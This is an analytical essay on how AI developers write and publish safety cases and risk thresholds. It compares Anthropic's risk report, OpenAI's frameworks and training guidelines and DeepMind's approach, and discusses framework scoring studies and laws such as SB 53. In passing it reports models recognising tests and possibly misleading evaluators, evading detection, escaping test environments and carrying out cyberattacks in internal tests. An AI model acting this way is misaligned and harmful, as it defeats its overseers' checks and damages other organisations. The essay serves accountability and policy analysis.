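Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, published under its Responsible Scaling Policy, has 186 pages, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, two of which have four subclaims each. A critic can write "I reject Claim 5.2", and any reader can find the passage. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so a critic who thinks Anthropic has missed a route to catastrophe can reject that claim.

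The headings of these claims express likelihood in words, which makes the steps between them harder to check. In Claim 3, Anthropic rates it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gives four lines of support, each with its own rating in the heading: experience with earlier models ("unlikely"), experience with adversarially designed training ("somewhat unlikely"), the way it trained these models ("somewhat unlikely"), and its alignment assessment ("unlikely"). The overall conclusion is therefore stronger than any of the four findings that support it.

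Such a step can be sound if the four lines of evidence are independent. Suppose a reader initially puts the probability of hidden misalignment at 50 per cent. Each "unlikely" finding alone would lower it to 20 per cent, and each "somewhat unlikely" finding to 35 per cent. If the four are independent, together they lower the probability to about 2 per cent. If they all share one flaw, it could stay near 20 per cent. A critic could accept every line of evidence and still reject "very unlikely" by arguing that models which recognise tests would have misled Anthropic in several lines of evidence at once.

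Anthropic's August risk report lists, near the front, changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to replace a threshold, such as ambiguity in the old one. But METR thought the mid-July models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research, and when models are that close, outsiders can't easily tell whether a new threshold is a better measure or just a more convenient one. Anthropic could remove that doubt by judging each model against both the old and new thresholds for one reporting period.

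The report's limitations section also lists four doubts. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as they grow, they may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. These admissions are useful, but a doubt becomes a condition for overturning the conclusion only when the company ties it to something observable, such as a rate of test recognition above which it would no longer rely on the alignment assessment.

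Anthropic has changed its published conclusions in at least two cases. SC Media reports that it raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents, including three models that carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had given in February and disclosed that its filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 11 months, covering 133 million exchanges with contractors. In both cases a reader can see which fact accompanied the change. The changes would be more convincing if each report named in advance the kinds of incident that would raise a rating, because readers would then have less reason to suspect the company of choosing the size of the increase afterwards.

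Some of the criticism also reaches readers only with Anthropic's permission. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August argument about misalignment under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

### OpenAI's overlapping rules

OpenAI's rules are spread over several documents, so a critic who wants to show that the company broke a rule must first establish which rule applied. The *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets new legal duties in California and the European Union. When it published the second document, OpenAI (2026) said that the first remained the foundation of its approach. In August the company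 admitted that its safety rules were outdated and began to rewrite them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test.

The newer framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. A critic can use these thresholds, but a definition of acceptable risk also needs a limit on likelihood. The framework requires the remaining risk to fall within "acceptable levels" but sets no limit on how likely an incident of that size may be. One reviewer could put the yearly chance at one in a hundred and another at one in a million, and both could call it acceptable.

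OpenAI's thresholds are firmest for cyberattacks. A model reaches the top tier if, for example, it can find unknown flaws and write working attacks against "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the older framework's Critical threshold, which it described in very similar terms. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the decision meant stronger safeguards. Outsiders could read the top tier's description three months before OpenAI applied the equivalent threshold to Astra, against its commercial interest. They could still dispute how many systems count as "many".

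The thresholds for loss of control are much weaker, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. A model reaches the second of the three tiers when it works at an expert's level and can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. OpenAI's tests might well miss this ability in a model that was hiding it, so a failure to find it is weak evidence that the model is below the tier. OpenAI partly allows for this in its general rules. It treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, and it has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

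OpenAI says its decisions on thresholds reflect "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Experts often have to judge this way, but a critic who reads only that sentence cannot tell which result was decisive. If they refute one test, the company can reply that it relied on the rest. OpenAI makes a better promise in the same framework, which is to document a justification for accepting the risks, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". That would answer the questions about reasoning and about what would overturn the conclusion if the critic could read it, but the promise doesn't mention publication.

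OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training safety cases come closest to requiring a hostile reviewer. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, the training team writes a safety case that covers how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A different employee then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report with an independent estimate of the risk, which the training team has to answer. Senior research and safety leaders review the result with the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, OpenAI's leadership could reject the recommendations of its internal safety group.

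The guidelines also cover what would overturn the argument. If someone finds a new problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, OpenAI should immediately carry out a plan to pause all affected training. The run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. These are definite events, and an auditor could check the records to see whether a pause followed.

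An employee who writes a dissent report still works for the company whose project they criticise, and outsiders may never see the report. OpenAI's guidelines mention internal oversight bodies and auditors as readers of the safety case. They mention public disclosure only for the results of investigations into serious incidents. The guidelines are new, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had co-led its safety cases programme, according to Korbak and colleagues.

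OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. It also makes an unusually exact claim, that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An auditor could test this by timing a halt. A critic could accept the 35 seconds but object that nobody has shown how long OpenAI would take to notice the problem and give the order.

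### Google DeepMind, and the answers side by side

Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The September 2025 version calls for a review of a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of these levels. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is one example of such an argument.

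| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm defined? | Through a threat model and a list of specific pathways | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, with no acceptable probability | "Severe" harm, with the exact size left open |
| Is the threshold fixed in advance? | Yes, but Anthropic changed two of them before the August report | Yes for cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, mostly exploratory for loss of control | Capability levels set in advance |
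| Is the reasoning written down? | Yes, in eight public claims | Yes, but with no promise to publish it | Yes, for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Are known objections listed? | Four limitations | In a dissent report for each safety case | About half of those that outside reviewers later recorded |
| What would overturn the conclusion? | Any of the four limitations, if it proved serious enough | Conditions recorded with each justification, and new flaws that trigger a pause | A model that passed both the stealth tests and the awareness tests |

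The answers in the table come from different kinds of document. Anthropic's come mainly from a published argument about models it is using, and DeepMind's from a published argument about a single model in 2025. Most of OpenAI's come from rules for arguments it intends to write. OpenAI's procedure could produce better safety cases than Anthropic's reports, but outsiders cannot yet read one of those cases to check.

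### Twelve frameworks scored against 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the policies that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Its 65 weighted criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, the passage the score is based on, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company that thinks a score is unfair can therefore say which passage the researchers misread, so the study meets its own standard better than most of the frameworks do.

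Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
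| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they would gain least in risk analysis, where even the best available practices score only 39 per cent. In its risk analysis, a company has to state what a hostile reviewer most needs to know, namely how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that it has exceeded that limit.

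Almost all the companies were weak in three areas. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody had yet identified. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. For measures against loss of control, they mostly described research still to be done. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause in development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

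The scores measure only whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. The benchmark is demanding because it comes from industries with decades more practice. The study dates from December 2025, so it predates OpenAI's legal framework and training guidelines and Anthropic's 2026 risk reports. It is better evidence of how the companies write policies than of how well they argue that a particular model is safe. The researchers concluded that the frameworks worked better as tools for a company's own use than as a means for outsiders to hold the company to account.

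### Whether there is anything to audit

In September 2026, many people in the industry were discussing outside evaluators who would check companies' safety cases and their promises to slow down. Ajeya Cotra of METR values those roles but thinks the science cannot yet support them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the companies do not make structured, standardised claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

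She argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Even forecasts for the next few months are uncertain, because AI systems that improve AI systems might suddenly become far more capable. Under these conditions, companies' claims are too general to test, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions, so an auditor would have little to verify.

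Cotra wants outside researchers to produce evidence instead. They would form hypotheses about the risk, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying data as they could. Other companies could then copy methods that work. She says today's reports leave out too much practical detail for them to do that. Scientists with no stake in faster progress could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less from hiring friendly ones. Cotra admits that full openness is impossible. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

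Her description fits some documents better than others. OpenAI's "holistic judgment" gives an auditor very little to test. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, and METR has found specific faults in earlier versions of them. The outside reviewers also found specific faults in DeepMind's premise about human oversight. These reviewers could not verify or refute the top-level claims, but they could show that certain steps did not follow. Finding such gaps is useful to a company about to make a decision, and it does not require a settled science of loss of control.

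Many claims lower in the argument are factual ones that an auditor can check today, such as whether OpenAI can stop a job in 35 seconds, whether someone wrote a dissent report before a training run began, and whether the team answered it. If an auditor confirms a long list of such facts, the public may take this as confirmation that the model is safe. Auditors can reduce that danger by naming in their report the critical claims they did not examine.

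Cotra's preference for evidence over claims also has a drawback. If OpenAI published every test result and log it safely could, without an argument, critics could form their own views, as she hopes, but they could not tell which results had persuaded the company or what it would do if one turned out to be wrong. If the company published only an argument, they would have to take its evidence on trust. A critic needs both, with each result attached to the claim it supports. The dispute is then mostly about which should come first. If companies keep training more capable models while the science matures, they have to justify doing so now, with whatever claims they can support. This is also why AISI began writing safety case sketches while experts still disagreed.

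### Duties to publish and duties to argue

A law can require a company to publish documents or to justify a decision, and publishing is much easier. M's company could meet a duty to publish by releasing the sentence "M is safe for internal use" with its 200 trial results attached. To justify the decision, it would also have to explain why 200 failures are enough.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) mainly requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law therefore gives a framework some force, but how much depends on what the company chose to write in it.

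Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code requires signatories to justify why they consider a model's remaining risks acceptable and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. OpenAI's promise to document both follows the Code closely. But companies send this justification to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish all of it. A critic outside government may therefore never see it, though they can read the Californian framework, which doesn't have to contain an argument for any particular model.

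The newest commitments in the United States are voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before the standards are set. An auditor of internal controls might confirm that a company followed its procedure for approving a model without checking whether the argument for approval was sound. OpenAI has presented its agreements with four embedded assessors as part of meeting its White House commitments, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible.

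### Why companies stay vague

Some vagueness is honest, because a company that does not know how likely a catastrophe is would mislead readers by giving a probability to two decimal places. It can still say what it doesn't know, give a range, and say what result would change its assessment.

Security and trade secrets can justify redactions, and a full description of a monitoring system might help a future model that had read it avoid detection. But most of what a critic needs is not sensitive in these ways. The right-hand column below gives invented alternatives to wording that companies have used, none of which would reveal a method.

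| Published wording | What a critic cannot establish | Wording open to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will not deploy a highly capable model until risks are "sufficiently minimized". | How much risk would be too much | We will deploy the model only if outside experts fail in at least 99 of 100 attempts to get past its safeguards. |
| The decision reflects a "holistic judgment". | Which evidence decided it | Two tests decided it. If the model had passed either, we would have delayed release. |
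| The company "may consider" a pause. | Whether it broke its word by carrying on | We will pause within a day of any confirmed escape from a test environment. The chief scientist decides when to resume. |

Secrecy can also harm safety. Cotra notes that social and legal barriers make it hard for rivals to share details of training and monitoring privately. When a company leaves these details out of its reports, other developers may repeat mistakes it has already found.

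Companies also have a less creditable reason to keep thresholds vague, which is that a precise one can force them to delay a release. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. People under that kind of pressure have little reason to write down a condition that could stop a release, although this episode concerned security rather than the wording of documents.

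Companies may also fear that a precise statement will become evidence against them. The US Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business claims, and its investigators can check "we monitor every training run" against a company's internal records far more easily than "we take monitoring seriously". The fines in SB 53 may also encourage companies to write the vaguest framework that satisfies the law, because a promise to pause at a stated threshold is much easier to break than a promise to act "as appropriate".

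Legislators could change that incentive without removing the penalty for breaking a promise. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about risk already exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, which gives some protection to a developer whose careful estimate turns out to be wrong. A law could require a minimum level of precision, so that publishing a framework with no measurable threshold for a major risk would be a violation.
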